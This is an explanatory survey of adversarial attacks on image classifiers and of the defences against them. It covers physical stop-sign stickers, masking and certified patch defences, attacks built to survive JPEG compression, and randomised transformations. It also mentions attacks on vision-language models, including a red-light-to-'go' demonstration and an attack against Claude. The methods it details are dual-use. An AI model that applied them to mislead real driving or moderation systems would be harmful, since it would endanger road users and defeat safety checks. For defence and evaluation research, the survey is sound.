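δ is the perturbation, and M is a mask that confines it to chosen parts of the sign. N penalises colours a printer can't reproduce. The last term is the average loss on the target label y* over many pictures xᵢ of the sign. Tᵢ rotates and scales the perturbation to match each picture. Unlike Athalye and colleagues, they used real photographs from different distances and angles as well as simulated changes, because simulation can miss physical effects.

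To choose where to put the stickers, they first computed a perturbation over the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated the changes in a few places. They then used the mask to limit the perturbation to those places and recomputed it. The result was a few black and white rectangles, which they hoped passers-by would take for graffiti.

They tested the stickers from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away, then filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour. A classifier trained on American signs classified the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit in all 15 positions and in 84.8% of the sampled video frames. A second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, classified it as a speed limit of 80 in 80% of the positions and 87.5% of the frames. The margins were sometimes small. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, the first classifier assigned a probability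 of 37% to the speed limit and 31% to the stop sign.

The researchers had also cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled the frame. When they made the crop partly random, the share of images given the target label fell to 70% for the first classifier and 60% for the second, although the classifiers still mislabeled 90% and 100% of the images, respectively.

In their October paper, Lu and colleagues objected mainly to the use of images cropped by hand. Cropping closely and resizing removes most of the effect of distance, and no one is there to crop the images in a moving car. They ran YOLO and another detector, Faster R-CNN, on the images and videos that Eykholt and colleagues had published, and both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. They concluded that there was no evidence that anyone could make a physical object that fools a detector.

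Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) overturned that conclusion about two months later, in December, when *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* presented a stop sign that fooled Faster R-CNN. They created patterns that lowered the detector's average score for the sign over frames from a dozen videos, then printed them and stuck them on a real sign. The two milder patterns made little difference once printed. With the most extreme one, the detector found the sign in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for an ordinary sign nearby, even though the ordinary sign was smaller. Patterns confined to part of the sign still failed at close range, but Eykholt and colleagues reported that an improved version of their sticker method could fool YOLO.

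Lu and colleagues were right that attacks computed for a single view are a poor guide to the danger on the road, but better attacks turned out to be possible, which they had doubted. Their own successful adversarial sign had to be heavily altered.

### Why coarse patterns survive

A camera can record only so much detail. A full-sized American stop sign is about 76 cm wide, and the classifiers that Eykholt and colleagues attacked used images 32 pixels wide. If the sign fills the image, each pixel covers about 2.4 cm. A pattern of alternating black and white 5 mm squares averages out to grey within each pixel, while a black strip 10 cm wide still covers about four pixels. Eykholt and colleagues also note that a physical perturbation can't be arbitrarily faint, because the camera must be able to register it.

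Compression errors also matter little when the change is large. Darkening a whole 8-by-8 block by 100 steps lowers its average-level coefficient by 800. At JPEG quality 75, rounding can change that coefficient by at most 4, or 0.5% of the attacker's change. Black and white also remain easy to distinguish when the light dims or the printer gets its colours slightly wrong, but such errors can hide a perturbation of a few steps.

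In their December experiments, Lu and colleagues compared faint and coarse patterns directly. They shrank each attacked image to half its resolution and enlarged it again, or smoothed away its fine detail, before running the detector.

| Type of attack | Detected with no defence | After shrinking and enlarging | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint, computed for one image | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
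| Obvious, computed over many frames | 12 of 260 | 27 of 260 | 19 of 260 |
| Most extreme pattern, printed | 78 of 209 | 72 of 209 | 85 of 209 |

Lu and colleagues suggest that faint perturbations work by adding up many tiny numerical effects, which any processing disturbs, while obvious ones work because the network recognises them as patterns. This is plausible, but besides being more visible, the obvious patterns had been computed over many distances, so they had been tested against resizing before anyone tried it as a defence.

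A visible perturbation does not always work. Tae and Lee's patch for a robot's camera was visible, yet JPEG compression stopped it much of the time. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* gives another example, using PaliGemma 2, a model that answers questions about images. The attacker has full access to the model and gives it an image of a red traffic light with the question "should I stop or go?" The attack repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the score of "go" relative to "stop". After 4 of the 20 steps, the model still rated "stop" as more likely. By the last step, it rated "go" as about 3,400 times as likely as "stop".

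That version changed the whole image slightly. NVIDIA also computed a patch on a white square to imitate a sticker, but only for one fixed position in a digital picture. NVIDIA says the patch would probably fail as a real sticker because it is so sensitive to placement, lighting and camera noise, and recommends expectation over transformation as the remedy. The demonstration shows that a vision-language model can misread a digital image of a traffic light, but not that someone could cause this at a junction.

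Other researchers are trying to close that gap. *PhysPatch* (2025) describes a method for attacking driving systems built on such models. The method chooses a patch's position, shape and content together, and considers only places in a street scene where someone could put it. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) still lists physical patches as a major concern for these systems.

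### Finding and masking patches

Compression and smoothing do little against a coarse pattern, so a defender can try to remove the patch instead. Because the patch is confined to one region, covering that region removes the attack completely and leaves the rest of the picture intact, but finding the patch is difficult.

In *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, Hayes (2018) looked for the patch with a saliency map, which estimates how much each pixel influences the model's answer. The influential pixels are fairly spread out in an ordinary photograph, but a patch produces a dense cluster of them. The defence keeps the strongest parts of the map, fills small gaps and discards small regions. It then blacks out the corresponding areas of the image before classifying it again.

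Against targeted patches on VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, the defence restored the right answer 98.0% of the time when the patch covered 2% of the image, but only 15.3% of the time when it covered 25%. When Hayes gave the defence the patch's location and filled the area in from its surroundings, recovery rose to 99.2% for the smaller patches and 68.5% for the larger ones, so most of the failures on large patches came from not locating them properly. The defence was also weaker against untargeted attacks, restoring only 63.0% at a patch size of 2%. These attacks stop at the first wrong answer and leave a fainter cluster in the saliency map.

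The defence damaged clean images too. It caused errors on 12% of them, reducing VGG-19's accuracy from 74.2% to 65.4%.

Hayes then defeated this defence by scattering the same number of changed pixels. Recovery fell from 98.0% to 29.9% when the changed pixels, 2% of the total, were spread over a quarter of the image, and to 4.6% when they were spread over the whole image. Scattering pixels is easy for someone uploading a file but much harder for someone with a sticker, so the result is less damaging for a defence meant only for cameras. *Saliuitl* (2025) develops the same defensive approach, using several saliency thresholds and checking whether there is a patch before filling it in.

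#### Certified masking

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change its answer on a particular image. *PatchCleanser* (2021) provides this proof without locating the patch. It uses a grid of masks large enough that at least one completely covers a patch of a given size, wherever the patch is.

The software first classifies the image once with each mask. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. If they don't, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the majority and adds every other mask in turn as a second one. If one of these minority answers stays the same with every second mask, the software returns it. Otherwise, it returns the majority answer.

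The proof applies to any image that the model classifies correctly, when clean, under every possible pair of masks. If someone adds a patch to such an image, one mask will hide it, and the model will then give the right label whatever second mask the software adds. A wrong label can't stay the same under every second mask, because one of them will hide the patch and restore the right label. The software therefore returns the right label whether a majority or a minority of the first masks produce it, even if the attacker knows how the defence works.

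*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) gives PatchCleanser's ImageNet results for a square patch covering 2% of the image. PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean images correctly, and its guarantee against the patch covered 62.1% of images. The other images aren't necessarily vulnerable, but they aren't proven safe.

The results can be much worse where small details matter. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested the method on 2,000 German traffic signs with patches covering 2.4% of the image. With a normally trained ResNet-50, it certified only 4.8% of the signs. A mask over the centre of a speed limit sign hides the digits, so 30, 50 and 80 look alike. On a smaller network, masks at the border caused errors on about 3% of images, but each of the four central masks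 caused errors on 50% to 59%. Because certification requires the right answer under all 666 single masks and pairs, those few positions prevented almost every sign from being certified.

Saxena and colleagues retrained the ResNet-50 on signs covered by pairs of the same masks, with extra emphasis on the centre. The certified share rose to 60.0%, while the defended model's accuracy on clean images fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. They also attacked the signs with actual patches.

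| Training | Accuracy under patches, no defence | Accuracy under patches, with masking | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76.6% | 74.6% | 4.8% |
| On masked signs | 80.7% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

With normal training, masking did slightly more harm than good. The 85.7% figure comes from patches computed against the undefended model, so an attacker who knows about the defense might lower it. No attack that meets the proof's assumptions can lower it below 60.0% on these images.

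Those rules, however, allow only one square patch, no larger than the defender planned for, with every other pixel unchanged. The stop-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues were several separate pieces, so the guarantee would not apply unless a single mask could cover them all. Saxena and colleagues tested only digital patches and left physical stickers for future work.

Masking is also slow, since checking one sign took 666 runs of the classifier. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) needs only one round of masks, arranged so that several masks cover each possible patch position. The number of runs then grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square. Lyu, Lin and colleagues report certified accuracy up to 13.4% higher than PatchCleanser's, with almost no loss on clean images. *MRCert* (2026) uses another successor to PatchCleanser, the masking defence PatchCURE,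 as its state-of-the-art baseline.

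## Compression tests with attacks designed to survive it

An attacker who knows that a website compresses every image can account for the compression when designing the attack. JPEG's rounding step makes this difficult, but researchers published two methods for handling it in 2017 and 2018. The same methods overturned the results of Guo and colleagues, who had tested their defence against attackers who did not know about it.

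### Why rounding stops a gradient attack

Suppose a cosine coefficient is 11 and JPEG's rounding step is 8. The coefficient rounds to 8, and it still rounds to 8 if the attacker raises it to 11.1. Its gradient is therefore zero, as is the gradient of nearly every other coefficient in the image. Projected gradient descent then has no direction to follow and never alters the image. A researcher who tested JPEG this way would find that the attack did no damage, which makes the defence look better than it does against an attacker who ignores compression.

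But a model is robust on an image only if no allowed change makes it err, and rounding doesn't guarantee that. If the attacker raises the coefficient to 12.1, it rounds to 16. Harmful changes can still exist, although the attacker can no longer use the gradient to find them.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defences from one machine learning conference, most of which their designers had presented as resistant to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design left an attacker without useful gradients. The three researchers defeated six of these seven completely and one partly.

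They also list signs that a defence has this problem. An iterated attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack, and an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it. The success rate should rise with the perturbation budget and reach 100% when the perturbation has no limit. Random search shouldn't find errors that a gradient attack misses. If the results break any of these rules, the attack is probably failing for lack of a good gradient.

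One of the seven, thermometer encoding, resembles JPEG's rounding. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, and 80% when they added adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. The original results already contained a warning sign, because the adversarially trained version was only 67% accurate on attack images computed on a different model, compared with 80% under the white-box attack.

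### A smooth substitute for rounding

In 2017, Shin and Song, in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, replaced rounding with a curve that has a useful slope:

r(x) = [x] + (x − [x])³

Here x is a coefficient divided by its rounding step, and [x] is x rounded to the nearest whole number. A value of 2.1 becomes 2.001, where the slope is 0.03, and a value of 2.4 becomes 2.064, where the slope is 0.48. The curve stays within 0.125 of true rounding.

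The slope is steepest just before a value would round to the next whole number, so the gradient is largest for coefficients whose rounded value a small adjustment will change. A fine-pattern coefficient close to zero gets almost no gradient, which leads the attacker away from changes that JPEG would erase.

Shin and Song attacked a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images. They computed the perturbations with the smooth version of JPEG but tested them with a real encoder. At a budget of 3/255 and a JPEG quality of 50, an iterated attack that ignored compression reduced the classifier's accuracy to 30.4%. Compression gave almost no protection against an attack computed for quality 50, which reduced accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 0.2% for the ordinary attack without compression.

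The smooth version is less accurate when compression is very strong. In *Deep Image Codec Control for Vision Models*, Reich (2023) compared its output with a real encoder's on an example image. At quality 50, the two typically differed by under 2 steps out of 255 (a PSNR of about 43 dB). At quality 1, they typically differed by about 32 steps (18 dB), while Reich's own version differed from the encoder by about 4.

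The size of the rounding steps explains part of the gap. At quality 1, the scaling rule multiplies the standard table by 50, so the entry of 16 for a block's average level becomes 800. A real encoder caps the entries at 255, but Shin and Song left out the cap, so their version rounded the average level to multiples of 800.

In *Differentiable JPEG*, Reich, Debnath and colleagues (2024) added smooth forms of this cap and of other details that earlier versions had missed. Their output was closer to real JPEG than the best earlier version's by 3.47 dB on average and 9.51 dB under strong compression, so typical errors were about a third and two-thirds smaller, respectively. The improvement matters mainly to attackers who face heavy compression, since the old and new versions were almost equally accurate at quality 50 in Reich's example.

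### Approximating only the gradient

Athalye and colleagues kept the real defence and approximated only its gradient, a method they called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image through the defence and the classifier to get the loss. To compute the gradient, the attacker replaces any step of the defence that has no useful gradient with a smooth function that behaves similarly.

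If the defence g barely changes the image, so that g(x) ≈ x, the replacement can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The gradient at the current attacked image x̂ is then

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂  ≈  ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

where f is the classifier's output. In practice, the attacker compresses the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the compressed version and uses it to adjust the uncompressed one.

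The identity function's slope of one can stand in for the true slope of rounding, which is zero, because an iterated attack moves far enough for the average slope to matter. Rounding is like a staircase, flat on every step but rising with an average slope of one.

If a coefficient starts at 3 and the rounding step is 50, an attack that adds 5 at each step raises it to 8, 13, 18 and 23, all of which JPEG rounds to zero. If nothing else in the picture changes, the gradient keeps pointing the same way. The fifth step raises the coefficient to 28, which JPEG rounds to 50, so the change appears in the compressed image with the coefficient at nearly twice its actual value. The attacker computes the next gradient from that image and can reverse the change if it didn't help. Individual steps are therefore unreliable, and BPDA often needs more of them than an ordinary attack.

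Athalye and colleagues also tried using the smooth replacement when computing the loss. This failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another. Shin and Song did the same with JPEG and succeeded, probably because their replacement closely resembles real JPEG at the qualities they tested.

Using the identity function leaves the gradient with no information about the compression. Reich criticises a method that adds JPEG's actual error to the image as if it were fixed noise for this flaw, because it gives the same gradient. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), a method for perturbing people's photographs to make them harder to turn into deepfakes, treats only the rounding step as the identity and differentiates the rest of JPEG normally. The paper presents this as both a new way to compute adversarial images and a way for the optimiser to detect which frequencies survive.

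The difference from BPDA with the identity function is small, however. Once rounding has a slope of one, dividing by the quantisation table and multiplying by it cancel out, as do the cosine transform and its inverse. The gradient for the brightness channel is then the same as if all of JPEG were the identity function, so the two methods differ only in the averaging of the chroma channels. With either method, the attacker learns which brightness patterns survive by compressing the image and looking at the result.

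These techniques aren't limited to JPEG, and Räber and colleagues have since built adaptive attacks against learned compression models.

### Five transformations and their refutation

Guo and colleagues tested five ways of transforming ImageNet pictures before classifying them. The three simple ones were JPEG compression at quality 75, reducing each colour from 256 levels to 8, and cropping. To crop, they cut 30 random squares of 90 by 90 pixels from each picture, enlarged them and averaged the classifier's predictions.

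The other two transformations rebuild the picture. Total variation minimisation keeps a random half of the pixel values and looks for the simplest image that fits them, by minimising

(mismatch with the kept values) + 0.03 · (total variation)

Total variation is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the second term penalises fine texture, including most faint perturbations. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from overlapping 5-by-5-pixel patches, taken from a database of a million patches of clean photographs. For each position, the software finds the 10 patches most similar to the attacked patch and picks one at random. None of the attacker's pixels remain, although the attacker still influences which patches the software chooses.

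Guo and colleagues first tested the transformations on an ordinary ResNet-50, which classified 76% of clean images correctly. Under attacks designed without accounting for the transformation, accuracy was 40% to 60% with cropping and 30% to 40% with total variation minimisation or quilting. They then trained new networks on transformed images. When the attacker computed perturbations on the old network, quilting stopped 80% to 90% of attacks. When the attacker had the new network but didn't know about the transformation, the network classified up to half of the attacked images correctly with the three strongest defences. JPEG and colour reduction were weak in this test, so the paper's claim of stopping 60% of gray-box attacks is not evidence for JPEG.

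Guo and colleagues argued that a good transformation should be both random and impossible to differentiate. An attacker can compute gradients through a median filter, for example, so they expected it to be a weak defence. Randomness should help because one perturbation must then work for every image the transformation might produce. The argument was reasonable, but they left for future work any attacks designed to defeat their transformations.

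Athalye and colleagues built those attacks. They first reproduced the defence's success on an Inception v3 classifier, where the strongest transformations kept accuracy above 60% at a normalised perturbation size of 0.01. They then chose a technique to overcome each obstacle the defence posed.

| Transformation | Obstacle for the attacker | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | Random choices | Expectation over transformation |
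| Colour reduction, JPEG | Rounding | BPDA with the identity function |
| Total variation minimisation, quilting | Random choices and no useful gradient | Both techniques together |

At the same perturbation size, accuracy fell to 0% even with the strongest defence. The attacks were targeted, each aiming for a randomly chosen wrong label, and all of them succeeded. Guo and colleagues had tested only untargeted attacks, which are easier.

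The paper's text gives the root-mean-square change for this budget as 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, but its results table gives 0.005. The normalised size of 0.01 is the Euclidean size of the change divided by that of the image, which equals the ratio of their root-mean-square values. No pixel value exceeds 1, so the root-mean-square change can't exceed 0.01, and 0.05 is impossible. A photograph with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5, which is fairly typical, gives exactly 0.005. The perturbations that defeated the defence were therefore about 1.3 steps out of 255, a tenth of the size stated in the text.

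The refutation assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works, but not which random choices it will make. According to a footnote based on correspondence with the defence's designers, quilting may be stronger if the attacker lacks complete information about the process. That protection would last only until someone discovered or reconstructed the details.

### What survival costs

An attack that survives compression may need a larger perturbation. The table compares targeted attacks that Shin and Song computed for no compression, for quality 75, or for four settings at once. All three attacks had a maximum change of 9/255. The last four columns give the attack success rate.

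| Attack computed for | Euclidean size | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No JPEG | 4.75 | 98.3% | 25.5% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Quality 75 | 4.82 | 72.3% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 0.7% |
| All four settings | 5.33 | 98.5% | 96.3% | 93.4% | 82.9% |

An attacker who knew that the quality would be 75 could raise the success rate from 25.5% to 94.6% with a perturbation only 1.5% larger. But that perturbation nearly always failed at the lower qualities. A perturbation designed for all four settings was 12% larger than the ordinary one.

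To cover several settings, the attacker combines their gradients and gives more weight to those where the attack is doing badly. If an untargeted attack has losses of 1 and 3 at two settings, Shin and Song's formula weights them 0.88 and 0.12. They tested only the qualities they had included, so the results don't show how well the attack would work at other qualities, such as 60.

The Euclidean sizes also understate how much compression hinders an attacker, because every attacker had the same maximum change and could use more of it. Another measure is how much that maximum must rise to reach the same success rate. At 7/255, the ordinary attack succeeded on 99.2% of uncompressed images. After compression at quality 25, the attack on all four settings succeeded on 69.1% at 7/255 and 82.9% at 9/255, so raising the maximum by 29% didn't make up the difference. This compression also lowered the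 defender's accuracy on clean images from 70.7% to 60.2%.

In *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization*, Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos (2025) compared the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack with a version that included JPEG at a single fixed quality, and with their own method. Their method queries the target system once per image, then searches for the best quality setting to use in the attack.

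| Attack | Average distortion | Success at quality 70 | At quality 80 | At quality 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0665 | 6.1% | 10.9% | 22.1% |
| With JPEG at one fixed quality | 0.0684 | 13.1% | 66.4% | 11.5% |
| With a search for the quality | 0.1210 | 64.2% | 66.2% | 66.3% |

The fixed quality was evidently 80. Including compression at that quality in the attack made it six times as successful there and increased distortion by only 3%. At quality 90, which compresses less, the same attack did worse than the ordinary one. A perturbation can evidently fit one set of rounding steps so closely that even milder compression disrupts it.

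Succeeding at all three qualities took 82% more distortion than the ordinary attack. This is much more than the 12% in Shin and Song's experiment, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable because the Carlini-Wagner attack starts with almost no strength to spare, while a sign attack with a fixed budget usually has plenty. The averages in the table are also conditional, presumably on the attack succeeding, so each row may cover different images.

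Attackers who plan for compression don't always regain their full success, as Tae and Lee found with their patch for a robot's camera. Compression may have removed most of the patterns that worked on that robot, or a better attack might have found others. Testing a single adaptive attack can't distinguish these possibilities, and a defender has to show that every attack fails.

#### Images that become adversarial when compressed

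A perturbation computed for one JPEG setting may work only after the image is compressed. One of Shin and Song's targeted attacks, computed for quality 25 at a budget of 7/255, succeeded on 64.5% of images after compression at that quality but on only 1.3% of uncompressed ones.

*CAA Toward Camouflaged and Transferable Adversarial Examples* turns this side effect into an attack triggered by JPEG compression or image scaling. Since the attacker doesn't know the target's exact settings, the method trains a generative network over many compression and scaling levels. On models built to be robust, the average fooling rate after preprocessing reached 96.3%. A website that checks uploads for adversarial perturbations before compressing them could therefore approve an image that misleads the classifier after compression.

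### Matching the perturbation to the picture

An attacker who doesn't model JPEG can also improve a perturbation's odds of survival by choosing patterns that compression tends to keep. Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda published such a method, called Input-Frequency Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation (IFAP), in *IEEE Access* in December 2025, and Doshisha University announced it in *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* in January 2026.

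IFAP computes a perturbation from the model's gradients and converts it into cosine frequencies. It then reshapes the perturbation so that its strength across the whole spectrum follows the image's. Earlier methods applied the same frequency filter to every image. With IFAP, a photograph of coarse fabric can receive more fine-grained change than one of a clear sky.

Such perturbations will probably survive JPEG. Rounding erases weak patterns most reliably at frequencies where the picture itself has almost no strength, and IFAP puts little of its perturbation there. Strong enough compression could remove the perturbation, but it would also remove much of the picture's texture.

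Yoshida and Okuda tested IFAP on images of house numbers, ordinary objects and textures such as terrain and fabric. According to Doshisha University's announcement, the perturbations resembled the original pictures more closely than those of existing methods and survived JPEG and blurring better. The announcement gives no success rates, perturbation budgets or JPEG quality settings, so the size of the advantage is unclear. Yoshida and Okuda introduced one of the similarity measures, which compares the perturbation's spectrum with the picture's. IFAP forces the two spectra to match, so a high score on this measure is unsurprising. The announcement also describes the perturbations as more natural-looking but mentions no test with human viewers.

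*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) weakens the high frequencies of the gradient while computing an attack on commercial models that process images and text. Against Anthropic's Claude, the attack's success rate was 9.3 percentage points higher than an earlier method's after JPEG compression at quality 75, and 16.0 points higher after cropping. Some of this gain may come from the attack being stronger before compression or cropping, so these differences don't measure survival alone.

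### Adversarial training as a baseline

Adversarial training tries to change the model's answers instead of removing the perturbation. In the version by Mądry and colleagues, the training software looks for the model parameters θ that minimise

E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every value of δ between −ε and ε

For each batch of training images, projected gradient descent approximates the worst perturbation δ within the budget ε, and training then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss L on the attacked images. The trained model has ordinary gradients, so an attacker can use standard methods against it unchanged.

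Athalye and colleagues included adversarial training among the nine defences they tested and could not reduce its accuracy below what its designers had claimed. On CIFAR-10, it kept an accuracy of 47% at a perturbation budget of 0.031, while thermometer encoding alone kept 0%. Adding the encoding to adversarial training lowered the accuracy to 30%. They suggest that this happened because the combined model was trained against a weaker attack, which its designers had built to handle the encoding.

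In another example of training against a weak attack, Guo and colleagues compared their transformations on ImageNet with a network adversarially trained on images from one-step attacks on two models. The table gives accuracy at a normalised perturbation size of 0.06.

| Attack | Adversarially trained network | Cropping | Total variation minimisation | Quilting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3% | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
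| One-step gradient sign | 69.2% | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% |
| Iterated gradient sign | 5.1% | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% |
| DeepFool | 1.8% | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 22.2% | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% |

The adversarially trained network resisted the kind of attack it had trained on but had almost no defence against iterated gradient sign attacks and DeepFool. Guo and colleagues concluded that their transformations were 18 to 24 times as robust against DeepFool. They acknowledged that the transformations had an advantage, because the attacker had full access to the adversarially trained network but didn't know about the transformations. When Athalye and colleagues removed that advantage, accuracy with the strongest transformation fell to 0% at a sixth of this perturbation size.

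Adversarial training also has limits. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel gives little protection against perturbations measured in other ways, and that others had found the method hard to apply to ImageNet. Researchers have since trained many such ImageNet models, and they usually measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) presents a faster attack that succeeded more often than AutoAttack on 13 of 15 robust ImageNet models and on 95 of 105 models overall. Published robust accuracies for adversarially trained models are therefore often slightly too high, even though these models don't hide their gradients.

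## Random transformations as a defence

Soares de Souza and colleagues found that a perturbation fitted to one JPEG setting can fail at another. A defender could exploit this by having software pick a transformation at random from a list after the image arrives. The attacker may know every transformation on the list, but has to finish the perturbation before the software picks one.

Random transformations help only if the classifier's response to an attacked image varies greatly from one transformation to the next. If the same perturbation works under most transformations, the attacker doesn't need to guess which one will be applied.

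### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, put two random steps in front of ordinary ImageNet classifiers, which need no retraining. The first step resizes a 299-by-299 image to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels square. The second places the result at a random position on a 331-by-331 canvas and fills the rest with zeros. An image r pixels wide fits in (332 − r)² positions, which is 1,089 at the smallest size and 4 at the largest. The 32 sizes together give 12,528 possible patterns.

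Xie and colleagues tested the defence on 5,000 images that all their networks classified correctly when clean. The table gives the accuracy of one network, Inception-v3. In the last column, the attacker knew about the defence and computed each perturbation to fool the network under 21 fixed transformation patterns at once. They ran this slower attack on 500 of the images.

| Attack | No defence | Defence, unaware attack | Defence, attack on 21 patterns |
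|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97.3% | – |
| Fast method, 2/255 | 33.2% | 65.1% | 41.2% |
| Fast method, 5/255 | 31.1% | 54.5% | 34.0% |
| Fast method, 10/255 | 33.0% | 52.4% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 81.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0% | 96.9% | 62.9% |

The defence undid nearly all DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks made without knowledge of it, but far fewer such attacks made with the fast method. JPEG compression showed the same pattern, because attacks that stop as soon as they succeed are easy to undo. Even randomly changing the brightness, without resizing or padding, raised accuracy under DeepFool from 0% to 79.4%.

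One fixed transformation worked as well as thousands of random ones. When Xie and colleagues enlarged attacked images from 330 to 331 pixels, accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack rose from 2.6% to 97.8%. The 96.9% in the table is therefore better evidence that these perturbations are fragile than that 12,528 random patterns are hard to attack.

The attack on 21 patterns already cancelled the defence's benefit against the fast method at 10/255, where accuracy was 32.8% with the defence and 33.0% without it. Xie and colleagues considered an attack on all 12,528 patterns but called it computationally impossible and thought it might never converge.

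### The 2017 contest

Xie and colleagues entered a version of the defence in a contest at NIPS 2017, a machine learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. The organisers ran 91 untargeted and 65 targeted attacks on 5,000 secret images, with budgets of 4/255 to 16/255, then ran 107 defences on the resulting images. The attackers could not see the defences or test images on them.

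For the contest, Xie and colleagues put their random steps in front of an adversarially trained network and averaged its predictions over 30 random patterns per image. They came second with a score of 92.4%. The same network without the random steps scored 77.3% and came 56th.

These scores are averages over 156 attacks, many of them weak. Even the best targeted attack produced its intended label only 40% of the time. Kurakin and colleagues also calculated each defence's accuracy against the attack that damaged it most. This worst-case accuracy was 25.2% for Xie's entry and 1.9% for the network alone, so the random steps helped against attackers who knew nothing about them. The entry in 24th place had the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%.

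### Sampling the patterns

Instead of trying every pattern, an attacker can use expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over a few freshly drawn patterns at each step. Athalye and colleagues used this method to reduce Inception-v3's accuracy to 0% with a maximum change of 0.031, or about 8/255. The earlier attack had left accuracy at 32.8%, even with a larger budget of 10/255. The new attack also produced the randomly chosen wrong target label for every image, although Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong in all ten runs.

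They say that the older attack had overfitted to its 21 fixed patterns. One of Xie's experiments shows how easily this happens. A 330-pixel image fits on the canvas in only four positions, and Carlini-Wagner perturbations that fooled Inception-v3 in three of them still left 70.2% of images correctly classified in the fourth. An attack that uses new patterns at every step has to exploit what the patterns have in common instead of the details of any one. They have a lot in common, since the largest version of the image is only 10% wider than the smallest.

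The same approach defeated stochastic activation pruning, a defence that puts its randomness inside the network by switching off randomly chosen units each time the network runs. Its designers had tested it only against attacks that take a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at every step and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at the same budget.

### A random JPEG quality for every block

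In SHIELD, Das and colleagues tried to make the transformation harder to predict by compressing each 8-by-8 block of the image at a quality of 20, 40, 60 or 80, chosen at random. Four copies of a ResNet-50, each retrained on images compressed at one of these qualities, then vote on the label. A 299-by-299 image has 1,444 blocks, counting the partial ones at the edges, so there are 4¹⁴⁴⁴ ways to compress it.

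The table compares SHIELD with ordinary JPEG compression on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The attacker had the original network but didn't know about the compression or the retraining.

| Attack | No defence | JPEG, quality 20 | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 67.7% | 72.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 10.3% | 67.3% | 71.9% |
| Iterated gradient sign, 4/255 | 7.5% | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Fast method, 4/255 | 18.4% | 55.8% | 59.3% |

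SHIELD was three to five percentage points more accurate than quality 20 alone, but the table doesn't show whether the random choices contributed to this. Das and colleagues also tested eight retrained networks that each voted on one copy of the image, compressed at a fixed quality. This version, which used no randomness, was slightly more accurate than SHIELD on clean images and at every budget tested. They preferred SHIELD because it needed half as many votes. They also hoped that its randomness would hinder attackers who knew about the defence, but these tests couldn't measure that.

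A year later, Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019) tested SHIELD against such attackers in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*. They ran PGD on 1,000 images for 20 steps with a budget of 16/255, twice the largest in the original tests. They used Shin and Song's smooth version of JPEG to get a gradient through the compression.

To handle the randomness, the attack compressed the whole image at each of the four qualities, passed all four versions through all four networks and averaged the 16 sets of scores. It did not imitate the block-by-block choices. This probably works because each block has only four possible versions, and the effects of 1,444 separate choices largely average out over a picture.

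| What the attacker had | Accuracy of SHIELD |
|---|---|
| No attack | 63.3% |
| The type of network only | 38.1% |
| The defence's design, but none of its networks | 21.4% |
| The design and one of the four networks | 20.3% |
| Everything except the random choices | 1.7% |

With full access, the attacker also got the label they wanted on 64.3% of images, even though they aimed for the one to which the defence gave the lowest probability. Cornelius and colleagues suspected that the four networks were too alike because all had started from the same trained weights. When they trained four new networks from scratch, targeted success fell to 48.9%, which they describe as an improvement in robustness. But accuracy was still only 2.2%, so the improvement would matter only to a defender who can tolerate wrong answers as long as the attacker doesn't choose them.

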